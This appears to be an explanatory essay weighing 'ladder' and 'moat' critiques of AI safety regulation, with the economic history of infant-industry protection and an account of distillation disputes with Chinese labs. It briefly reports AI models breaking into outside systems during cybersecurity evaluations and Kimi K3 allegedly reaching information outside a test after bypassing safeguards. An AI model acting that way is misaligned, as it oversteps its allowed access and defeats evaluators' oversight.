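# Kicking Away the Ladder and Incumbent Advantage: Two Critiques of AI Safety Regulation

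## The two arguments and what each one claims

"Kicking away the ladder" and "incumbent advantage" are two objections to AI safety regulation. Critics who raise them argue that limits on advanced AI protect whoever is already ahead, whether leading countries (the first objection) or leading companies (the second). Both objections came up in July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that it said rivalled the best American ones and that anyone would be able to download. Officials in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown, and a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked them to promote such models instead (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition",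 according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that make them, keep their best models on servers they control and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

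A rule with a compute threshold applies to a developer only if training its model took more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Within days, people in the industry were calling the number arbitrary, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. Supporters of the strictest limits usually base their case on catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm, such as an attack with an engineered virus or the loss of human control over AI systems.

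### Ladder and moat

The ladder critique comes from development economics, where Ha-Joon Chang revived Friedrich List's phrase "kicking away the ladder" for countries that forbid latecomers the methods they themselves used to grow rich. Critics who apply it to AI argue that cross-border rules protect the United States and hold back China and the many countries with no frontier developer of their own. These rules include bans on selling advanced chips, limits on foreign use of American models, and action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

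Critics of this kind can cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September 2026 proposed measures against Chinese AI that he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He is quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), where Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls the proposals hostile and groundless. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and not a neutral source, but the quoted words are Amodei's own. His reason for wanting a wider lead is still disputed. In a post that Anthropic published in July, he said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it to win permanent military superiority. That is a security argument, and it can be judged separately from any effect on Anthropic's sales.

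A latecomer such as China can complain about the countries ahead of it while countries further behind complain about it. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, noted that President Xi Jinping offered on July 17 to help other countries develop AI, while Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The moat critique comes from a different group: open-source developers, start-ups and their investors. A moat is a lasting barrier that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. In this critique, the rules protect the incumbents, a handful of American companies, and hold back competitors that may be in the same city. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access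 into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, a company that signed the Nvidia letter, so he has a stake in the alternative to those providers. The rules at issue are mostly domestic: compliance duties, tests, licences and restrictions on open weights. Sacks has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, though an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear.

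Some rules attract both complaints. A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would hurt both Moonshot and the American start-ups that build on Chinese models. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump in July asking him not to cut off the open models they use. Other rules attract only one complaint. The ladder critic would object to a ban on chip sales to China, which takes nothing directly from American start-ups. If every American developer had to undergo an expensive audit, the objection would come from the moat critic, since the rule would not restrict China.

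Europe fits neither pattern neatly. In 2023 Cédric O, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral and a former minister, warned that the European Union's AI Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to obey (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). France, Germany and Italy pressed for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could still enter the race. Their argument resembles the ladder critique, except that Europe was writing the rule for itself and no leading country was imposing it. It is the moat complaint made on behalf of national industries.

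### Motive, effect and fairness

People who favour either critique tend to conflate three charges. The charge of motive is that a rule's backers want protection from competitors. The charge of effect is that the rule protects them, whether or not they want it to. The charge of fairness is that the leaders did not have to follow the rule while they were rising.

The charges of motive, effect and fairness can each be true without the other two. Suppose a government requires a safety test before anyone releases a powerful model. In the first case, the leading company lobbied for the test to shut out a small rival, but the test costs only $10,000 and the leader also took it in its early days. Only the charge of motive is true. In the second case, the test costs $20 million and its only backer is a consumer group with nothing to sell. The leader paid the same sum when it was young, using a rich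 investor's money, but the rival has no such investor and closes. Only the charge of effect is true, because nobody wanted that result and the leader faced the same legal requirement. In the third case, the test costs $10,000 again and the consumer group is still its only backer, but the law is new. Only the charge of fairness is true, because nobody meant to shut out rivals and none loses ground, but every newcomer has a duty that the leader didn't have when it was growing.

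In his July post, Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses' use of open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal. He concedes the effect but denies the motive. Critics who quote the concession as an admission of motive confuse the two charges, as do defenders who think his denial answers the charge about effect.

Each charge calls for different evidence. The evidence on motive is what backers say in private, their lobbying records, and whether they support rules that put them at a disadvantage. Amodei appeals to the last of these when he says that Anthropic has favoured policies that slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. It also matters who else wants the rule. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)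 and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". A wish for protection from competitors is a poor explanation for Consumer Reports' support, but the companies may still want a similar rule for reasons of their own.

The critics' motives are open to suspicion too. Shepard observed that wider use of open-weight models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign for such models. If a commercial interest were enough to refute an argument, nearly every argument in this dispute would fail.

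The charge of effect rests on a comparison between the market with the rule and the market without it: which companies enter, which leave, and how much of its budget each spends on compliance. It doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the charge in its simplest form, arguing that domestic rules penalizing open-weight systems would favor closed ones, without accusing anyone. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that the burden of restrictions would fall mainly on American start-ups and enterprises that build on open models, and much less on the frontier labs. Both claims are forecasts about restrictions that the government was still discussing, so they have to be judged on their reasoning because there was no market outcome to measure.

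Amodei also replies to the claim about effect. He concedes that AI concentrates power, but he attributes this to scaling laws rather than regulation. Scaling laws are the observed pattern by which models improve as developers spend more resources on building them. If he is right, a market with three large sellers proves little about the rules, since the same three might have dominated without them. A given rule could still add to their advantage.

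Whether a rule is fair depends on whether a similar one existed when the leader was small, and whether the leader used the method it now wants to forbid. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) comes close to a charge of unfairness when it places distillation in a "long tradition" of learning from and improving on existing technology. Latecomers also have something to complain about in the history of approvals, because until July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which companies and agencies could use their most powerful models, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

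But the absence of a rule is ambiguous evidence, because governments may have left the early models alone because they weren't very dangerous. A fair comparison would match the leader's old models with newcomers' models of similar capability, not just match the companies by age.

A rule may be worth having even if all three charges against it are true. Seat belts, for example, would still save lives even if carmakers had lobbied for seat-belt laws to ruin a competitor.

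### The rules in dispute

Disclosure duties are the mildest kind of rule. A developer may release what it likes, but it must publish how it manages dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this type. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares them. Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms by varying the duties with a developer's size. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, proposed this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

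Requiring approval before release is a much stronger demand, because someone can refuse it. Mandatory testing becomes an approval requirement when a bad result blocks the release. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and has welcomed industry proposals that would entirely exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. Such an exemption addresses part of the moat critique, but only until a start-up's models become capable enough to require testing.

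Limits on open weights can bar developers from publishing them or customers from using weights that others have published. The Trump administration weighed sanctions on Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Timing matters more for these limits than for other rules because, as Nvidia's co-signatories and Amodei agree, a developer loses control of weights once they are released.

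Limits on who may use a model restrict its customers but leave the model on the developer's servers. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports critics' view that the company had helped bring this on itself by warning so often about danger. The ban is little evidence of whether Anthropic gave those warnings to win protection, since a plan to do so could have backfired. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) contrasts the G7 governments' discussions that month about access to American models for "trusted partners" with China's offers of cooperation to developing countries. Chip export controls similarly restrict who may buy the machines on which developers train and run models.

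In an agreed slowdown, the leaders themselves accept a limit on the pace of development. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition of July 28, 2026. As summarized in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for such a slowdown. The petition did not call for an immediate slowdown, but the ladder critic would still worry that if everyone slows down together, the current leaders will stay ahead.

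### From 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. By the autumn, opponents of such rules were speaking of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation toward its own interest. Biden's executive order followed in October, and in November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries called for closer scrutiny of the next generation of models. But at the Paris summit of February 2025 Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and Kraus describes a general retreat among liberal democracies that year. The retreat reversed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, just as Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes how these shocks coincided.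 The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and by October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the framework a de facto licensing system. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills, one of which would create a full licensing regime, and that none had become law. That same week the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to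 'monitor model safety'*.

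## What rich countries did while industrializing and later forbade

Friedrich List, a German economist, made the original ladder argument against Britain. He lived in Pennsylvania during the 1820s and took the protectionist side in American debates about tariffs. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he complained that Adam Smith and his followers reasoned as if the world were one community, when it consisted of nations at different stages of development. He argued that Germany's new factories needed tariffs on foreign manufactures until they could match Britain's, although he wanted free trade among the German states. He acknowledged that a nation must "sacrifice some present advantages in order to insure to itself future ones". Britain had grown strong behind tariffs, so in his view British writers who urged free trade on Germany and the United States were kicking away the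 ladder that Britain had climbed.

### How infant-industry protection works

List's remedy was infant-industry protection, the use of temporary tariffs or subsidies to shelter a new industry until it can compete with established foreign producers. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, had argued for it before him. The mechanism usually cited is learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better at making a thing by making it. On this account, a country that starts late has high costs only because it started late. If imports keep its factories from opening, its workers and managers never get the practice that would lower those costs.

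Suppose a country buys a million tonnes of steel a year and can import it at $100 a tonne. Its own steelmakers would have costs of $130 a tonne in their first year, but with experience these would fall by $10 a year until they settled at $90 in year 5. If a tariff keeps imports out and buyers pay the domestic cost, they spend $30 million more than they would on imports in year 1, $20 million more in year 2 and $10 million more in year 3. They break even in year 4. From year 5 the country saves $10 million a year, so it recovers the extra $60 million by the end of year 10. At 5% interest, recovery takes until year 13. At 15%, the savings never make up for the early losses.

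Economists have named two tests of protection after Victorian writers on the subject. An industry passes the Mill test if it can eventually survive without protection, and the Bastable test if its later gains also repay the early losses with interest. The steelmakers pass both tests at 5% interest but only the Mill test at 15%.

Passing both tests isn't enough to justify the tariff. An investor who could foresee costs of $90 might cover the early losses without help, so the case for the tariff also needs a reason why private investors don't. Perhaps the first mill trains workers whom rivals then hire, or perhaps lenders won't wait five years. The industry might also have developed without the tariff. If cheaper ore would have brought in domestic producers at $90 from year 8 anyway, then the tariff produced only the savings of years 5, 6 and 7, which total $30 million against a cost of $60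 million.

### Chang's history

In his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang, then an economist at Cambridge, made List's charge against the rich countries of his own day. In a 2003 report with the same title, he attacked what he called the "official history of capitalism", in which Britain overtook interventionist France through free markets and free trade.

The tariff record is hard to reconcile with that account. According to figures in the book, which Chang took from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, average tariffs on manufactures in 1820 were 45–55% in Britain and 35–45% in the United States. Chang also points out that France's average tariff stayed well below Britain's throughout the first half of the nineteenth century. Britain had cut its tariffs on manufactures to zero by 1875, when it was already the leading industrial power.

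The United States kept its tariffs while it caught up. Klein and Meissner's *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?* (2024) puts the average tariff for the industries it covers at around 45% in 1870 and about 30% in 1900. The American share of world manufactured exports rose from 2% in 1872 to 14% in 1913. Many weaker countries had no such choice. According to the version of Chang's report that FPIF published, colonial rulers imposed free trade on some, and unequal treaties imposed it on China, Siam, Persia, the Ottoman Empire and, until 1911, Japan.

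Chang makes a similar argument about institutions. The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and did not adopt another until 1912. Switzerland had no lasting federal patent law until 1888. The United States founded its present central bank only in 1913, and Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. By Chang's estimate, Britain in 1820 was somewhat richer per person than India was when he wrote, yet it lacked universal suffrage even for men and had no general limited liability for companies.

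The late adoption of these institutions supports the ladder argument less well than the tariffs do. Governments use tariffs to promote growth, but going without a central bank is not a growth policy, and neither was Switzerland's denial of the vote to women. At most, the late dates show that a country can industrialize before it has these institutions, which is a reason to be patient with poor countries that lack them. Patents are the exception, because weak patent protection lets local firms copy foreign inventions, which plausibly helped some countries catch up.

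### What the leaders later restricted

While it was industrializing, Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, until 1843. Chang was more concerned with the Washington Consensus, the set of policies that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and many economists recommended to poor countries in the late twentieth century. It included open trade, privatization, an independent central bank and the protection of intellectual property. From the 1980s the two lenders attached such policies to loans, so governments that needed money often had to lower tariffs and abolish import quotas. In Prospect's *Free trade fallacy*, Chang writes that the "poachers turned gamekeepers" when rich countries became strong protectors of patents.

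Trade law tightened in 1995 with the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members must grant patents of at least twenty years in nearly every field of technology. They may not tie subsidies to exports or require foreign-owned factories to buy local parts. They also accept ceilings on many of their tariffs. The poorest members have longer deadlines and some exemptions.

Douglas Irwin, a trade historian at Dartmouth College, thinks Chang exaggerates all this. In his 2004 review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, he points out that Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty at the base of the WTO's rules, lets governments restrict trade to promote selected industries. Many developing countries protected their industries in the 1950s and 1960s, and Irwin argues that those that stopped did so because the results disappointed them.

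Tariffs do remain available, up to a point. But evidence from the 1950s and 1960s is of little use in judging patent and subsidy rules that date from 1995, and a government that has borrowed from the IMF may have less freedom than the treaty text suggests. Trade law and loan conditions have reduced the choice of methods but not eliminated it.

### Did protection cause the growth?

Irwin's more damaging objection is that Chang shows that rich countries had tariffs and grew, but not that the tariffs caused the growth. The United States began with a literate population, widely distributed land, secure property and a large internal market with free trade across it. With those advantages it might have prospered despite its tariffs. Irwin also cites the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who found that the United States overtook Britain in income per person largely through higher productivity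 in services, which tariffs on manufactures did not protect.

Some countries protected their industries and stayed poor. Chang studied those that succeeded, which Irwin compares to studying smoking by looking only at people who lived to a great age. *Was It Stolper-Samuelson, Infant Industry or Something Else?*, a history of tariffs from 1789 to 1938, places Latin America beside the United States among the high-tariff regions. Latin America's tariffs rose earlier and more steeply than continental Europe's, but it did not catch up. However, the low-tariff regions were the European industrial leaders and Asia, much of which had free trade forced on it and also stayed poor. Comparing tariff rates and incomes therefore can't settle the dispute for either side.

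Statistical comparisons of countries have not settled the question either. Irwin's *Tariffs and Growth in Late Nineteenth Century America* (2001) acknowledges Kevin O'Rourke's finding that countries with higher tariffs in this period grew faster, even after he allowed for their initial income and savings. Later researchers traced much of that pattern to the 1880s. Klein and Meissner recount that economies were then recovering from a slump that had itself pushed tariffs up. Chang's claim that developing countries grew faster under the "bad" policies of 1960–1980 than under the "good" ones of 1980–2000 has the same weakness, since much else changed around 1980. Irwin's reply that China and India did better once they opened to trade has it too.

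The effects of tariffs are easier to examine in a single industry, and Irwin found a good case in tinplate, the tin-coated sheet used for cans. In 1864 Congress put a duty of more than 50% on imported tinplate, but the Treasury secretary took a comma in the law for a clerk's error and charged 15%. For most of the next quarter-century Americans bought their tinplate from Wales. Then the McKinley tariff of 1890 raised the duty from about 30% to more than 70%. By 1899 American mills had nearly 90% of the home market, and by about 1910 they were exporting and selling at lower prices than the British. This history seems to support List's argument.

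In *Did Late-Nineteenth-Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?* (2000), Irwin asked what would have happened without the McKinley tariff. He estimated how the chance of American tinplate production in a given year depended on the tariff, the price of iron, profit margins in Wales and the size of the market, then ran the model with the old duty left in place. The industry still appeared, but about ten years later than it actually had. American bar iron cost about 40% more than British iron around 1890, but at most 20% more around 1900. Learning mattered little, since doubling the industry's total past output cut costs by only about 2%. By 1900 the tariff had cost the country roughly $10 million to $30 million, even after counting the producers' profits and the government's revenue as gains. American iron had been expensive partly because of the tariffs on iron, so the tinplate tariff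 was making up for damage those tariffs had done.

Irwin calls his cost figures a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but the ten-year delay matters more, and a simpler version of his model gave a similar or shorter delay. The length of the delay depends on how easily know-how crosses borders. Welsh tinplate workers brought theirs to Pennsylvania. Keith Head's 1994 study of American steel rails assumed instead that nothing learned in Britain helped American firms, and in his simulation the United States without a tariff made no rails until almost 1913.

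Klein and Meissner studied more than 80 industries from 1870 to 1909. Successful industries may lobby for tariffs, which makes tariffs look helpful. To avoid this problem, Klein and Meissner relied on duties that were fixed sums, such as a dollar a pound. When foreign prices fell, these duties became a larger percentage of the price without any vote in Congress. Using only changes of this kind, they found that tariffs lowered output per worker, apparently by letting small, inefficient producers enter. They estimated that cutting the average tariff from 31% to about 18.5% would have raised output per worker by around $900, from a starting point of about $1,600. The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. In young industries such as electrical equipment and advanced chemicals, however, higher tariffs were associated with higher productivity. That result is statistically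 weak, and these industries made up only 6–8% of output, but they are the kind List's argument is about.

### Newer evidence from France and South Korea

In *How Did Developed Countries Industrialize?*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body, Shafaeddin argues that the early industrializers could not have succeeded without protecting their infant industries. The history of tariffs alone can't establish this, because testing whether protection works requires a case in which some producers got it and otherwise similar ones did not, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

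Napoleon accidentally created a test of infant-industry protection when he tried to shut British goods out of Europe from 1806. Smugglers still got them in, but by new routes, mostly through Gibraltar, Malta and other southern ports. British cotton yarn now had to travel farther to reach northern France, while little changed for much of the south. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, reconstructed the routes from shipping lists and compared 88 departments (administrative districts) of the French Empire in 1803 and 1812. Mechanized spinning capacity grew from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it grew most where the route to London had lengthened most. The departments with the most spindles were around Lyon in 1803 and on the Channel coast by 1812. Wool and leather, which Britain traded less, showed no such shift.

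The advantage outlasted the war. Each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The protected regions also had higher industrial output per person, although according to the published version of 2018 this gain lasted only into the second half of the century. France and Britain taxed each other's cottons after the war, so the north's lead over the south doesn't prove that northern mills could have competed with British yarn without protection. However, French cotton exports, which had to compete in foreign markets, rose substantially.

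This is good evidence that the mechanism exists but weaker evidence for the policy, since no official chose cotton as a promising infant industry. Napoleon disliked the industry's dependence on imported raw material and wanted to replace cotton with wool, flax and silk. Juhász also did not weigh the gains against what French buyers lost by paying more for yarn. She has warned against using her result to argue for protection today, when companies can move technology and people across borders far more easily. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier".

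In 1973 South Korea's government began a deliberate policy of promoting six heavy industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics. It feared an invasion from the North and could no longer count on American troops. The World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank had already blocked funding for a Korean steel mill in 1969. The World Bank argued that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that it would do better to specialize in something else.

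*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) compares the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Before 1973, output in the two groups had moved together. Afterwards, output in the targeted industries rose by 128% relative to the others, and output per worker by 17.2%. Their prices fell by nearly 10% relative to those of other industries, and Korean firms that bought their products also expanded. The lead persisted after the programme collapsed in 1979 with the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. The other industries did not shrink, so the gap did not arise simply because they were deprived of investment.

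The planners studied Japan's experience and chose products within Korea's reach, so the same programme might do much less in a country with worse prospects or worse planners. Growth in output also doesn't show whether the gains repaid the cost of the support. The government relied mainly on cheap credit, at interest rates about five percentage points below those on ordinary loans, and also gave tax breaks. Tariffs against competing imports hardly rose. Lane's findings therefore support temporary help for new industries, but provide much weaker support for the tariffs at the centre of List's and Chang's argument.

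Temporary protection has sometimes created a lasting industry, but the blanket tariffs of the nineteenth-century United States probably did little for most of the industries they protected. Chang's claim that infant-industry promotion was the key to most countries' development goes well beyond this evidence.

### What the argument needs

The ladder argument requires that the leaders used the method, that it helped them rise, that they now deny it to latecomers, and that their stated reason does not justify the denial. If any of these is false, the argument fails, though some other complaint may still be valid.

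The leaders clearly used tariffs. Irwin and Chang disagree about whether tariffs helped them, and the answer differs by industry. If a method did nothing for the leaders, they may still be hypocrites for forbidding it, but latecomers lose nothing by going without it. The restrictions on latecomers also vary in severity. The unequal treaties took away a government's control over its own tariffs. A lender who refuses to fund a steel mill leaves the borrower free to find the money elsewhere, as Korea did. WTO law falls somewhere between, since it bans export subsidies outright but allows cheap credit for a steelmaker unless another member can show that it has suffered harm.

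The last condition concerns the reason for the denial. Economists at the World Bank said that open trade would make poor countries richer. If they were right about conditions today, they were steering latecomers away from a bad method, even if protectionism had worked for a country in 1870. Irwin suggests one way they could be right, which is that competitive politics and limited government limited the damage from American protectionism, and many poor countries lack those restraints.

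Other reasons are unrelated to growth. British cotton mills employed young children during the industrial revolution, and cheap labour presumably helped the mill owners. A trade rule against child labour would deny that method to latecomers today, so it could meet the other three conditions. The rule would still be justified, because the harm to the children doesn't depend on who industrialized first. Latecomers could fairly say that they bear a cost the leaders escaped, and ask for help paying it.

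## The ladder argument applied to AI

Chinese officials have made the most formal version of the ladder argument about AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' work on AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to help the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) obtain and use AI. In September 2026 President Xi proposed an open-source AI community to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026).

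The ministry bases its case on the equality of states. Neither document mentions Chang or contains the historical part of his charge, that the leaders once used the methods they now forbid. The ministry did not reject safety rules, and in 2023 it also asked for risk-graded testing and AI that "always remains under human control". The 2025 plan calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive technology resources", so every government, including China's, could withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

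Chinese state media are more suspicious of safety talk. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), a Global Times investigation, describes recent foreign coverage of Chinese models as deliberate framing. One example is a Reuters story in which a security firm alleged that Kimi K3 could reach information outside a test after bypassing safeguards. The complaint about framing doesn't help readers judge whether the firm was right.

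Some scholars make a similar case on behalf of the Global South. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticize American policy for treating computing power as a measure of danger. They call the result "security-through-scarcity". For poorer countries, they argue, it amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment", because those countries end up renting AI from the North. *TWAILing AI Governance*, published in TWAILR, a journal of Third World approaches to international law, adds that the South mostly consumes what others produce, as it did in earlier technological revolutions.

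Some advocates for the Global South support limits on AI. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* describes the South as supplying data and labour to Big Tech and unable to catch up, but it calls for precaution and binding global rules that would place the heavier burden on the powerful.

Western critics often use the ladder phrase, but usually to make the moat complaint about companies. In 2023 the Press Herald reported that some investors and open-source advocates thought Google, Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed regulation as a way of "pulling up the ladder behind them". Contrary Research's *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect*, from an investment firm's research arm, uses the same words. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, makes the charge against Anthropic.

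Writers on AI rarely use Chang's argument explicitly. The clearest case is *Ha-Joon Chang — On AI*, which Edo Segal signs jointly with Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. An entry on Chang's phrase in the related *You On AI Encyclopedia* describes frontier AI as built on public investment, protected by industrial policy in the leading countries and "prescribed as a free-market opportunity for the rest". This description is faithful to Chang but is not an objection to safety rules. Anyone using Chang against AI safety regulation has to build most of the argument themselves.

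### What the leaders relied on

Critics who apply the ladder argument to AI need to identify a method that meets its conditions. Open research clearly meets the historical conditions. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published "Attention Is All You Need", which described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. A year later OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, built its first GPT model on that design.

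The transformer paper is still available to latecomers, but they can't read how the strongest current models work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains of a "permissioned frontier" that scientists can reach only by joining a few secretive labs. He may be right that this harms science, but OpenAI chose to withhold the details, and no government had forbidden anyone to publish. Safety rules that require disclosure would, if anything, reduce this secrecy.

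Text from the web was just as important. Konwinski points out that today's training data exists because people chose to keep the internet's infrastructure broadly accessible. Many publishers have since blocked the programs that collect text for AI training, or now charge for licences, so a new lab finds less free material than OpenAI did. They did this to protect their own work, and the restrictions also apply to OpenAI's next model.

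The leaders also trained their early models without asking a regulator for permission, and latecomers mostly still can. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a three-hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. A lab in Nairobi or Jakarta that repeated OpenAI's path to GPT-3 would have stayed far below that threshold even before President Trump revoked the order in 2025. This weakens Gupta and Reddie's argument that compute thresholds become a barrier to local innovation in the South. Their argument is stronger against chip export controls. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proponents of those controls intend to deny adversaries the economy-wide benefits of AI.

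### How distillation works

Distillation is a better candidate for the ladder, because it lets a latecomer learn directly from the leader's product and American officials are threatening to punish companies for it.

The developer of a new model, the student, collects many questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, whose parameters it never sees, and stores the answers. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's answer one word at a time, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual word a little more probable. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

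*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice, known as distillation, is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. It also noted that distillation can't copy everything a leading model can do, and that the developer of the new model still needs a lot of computing power.

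### The accusations against Chinese developers

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" in general. They object that the six firms reached American models through resellers and a grey market of intermediaries, which hid the users' identities and got around a ban on customers in China. According to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Anthropic has said that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about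 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has denied distilling, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI had made that model's weights free for anyone to download. The lists seem to have been compiled carelessly, though that doesn't clear the companies.

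Distillation itself is not illegal, so the labs rely on their terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training a competing system without its permission. When American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the US official who described the exchange to Reuters. The regulators said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

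Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. But the scale is evidence of how much effort the companies put in, and that effort may have helped them only a little.

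The raw quantities don't show how much distillation contributed either. The agencies estimate that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times as many. But a worked solution to a hard problem teaches a model far more than a random web page does. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that a strong teacher model turns part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem, though it also credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers and strong models of their own. To measure distillation's contribution, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, but nobody outside them can yet say how much.

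### Copying in the nineteenth century

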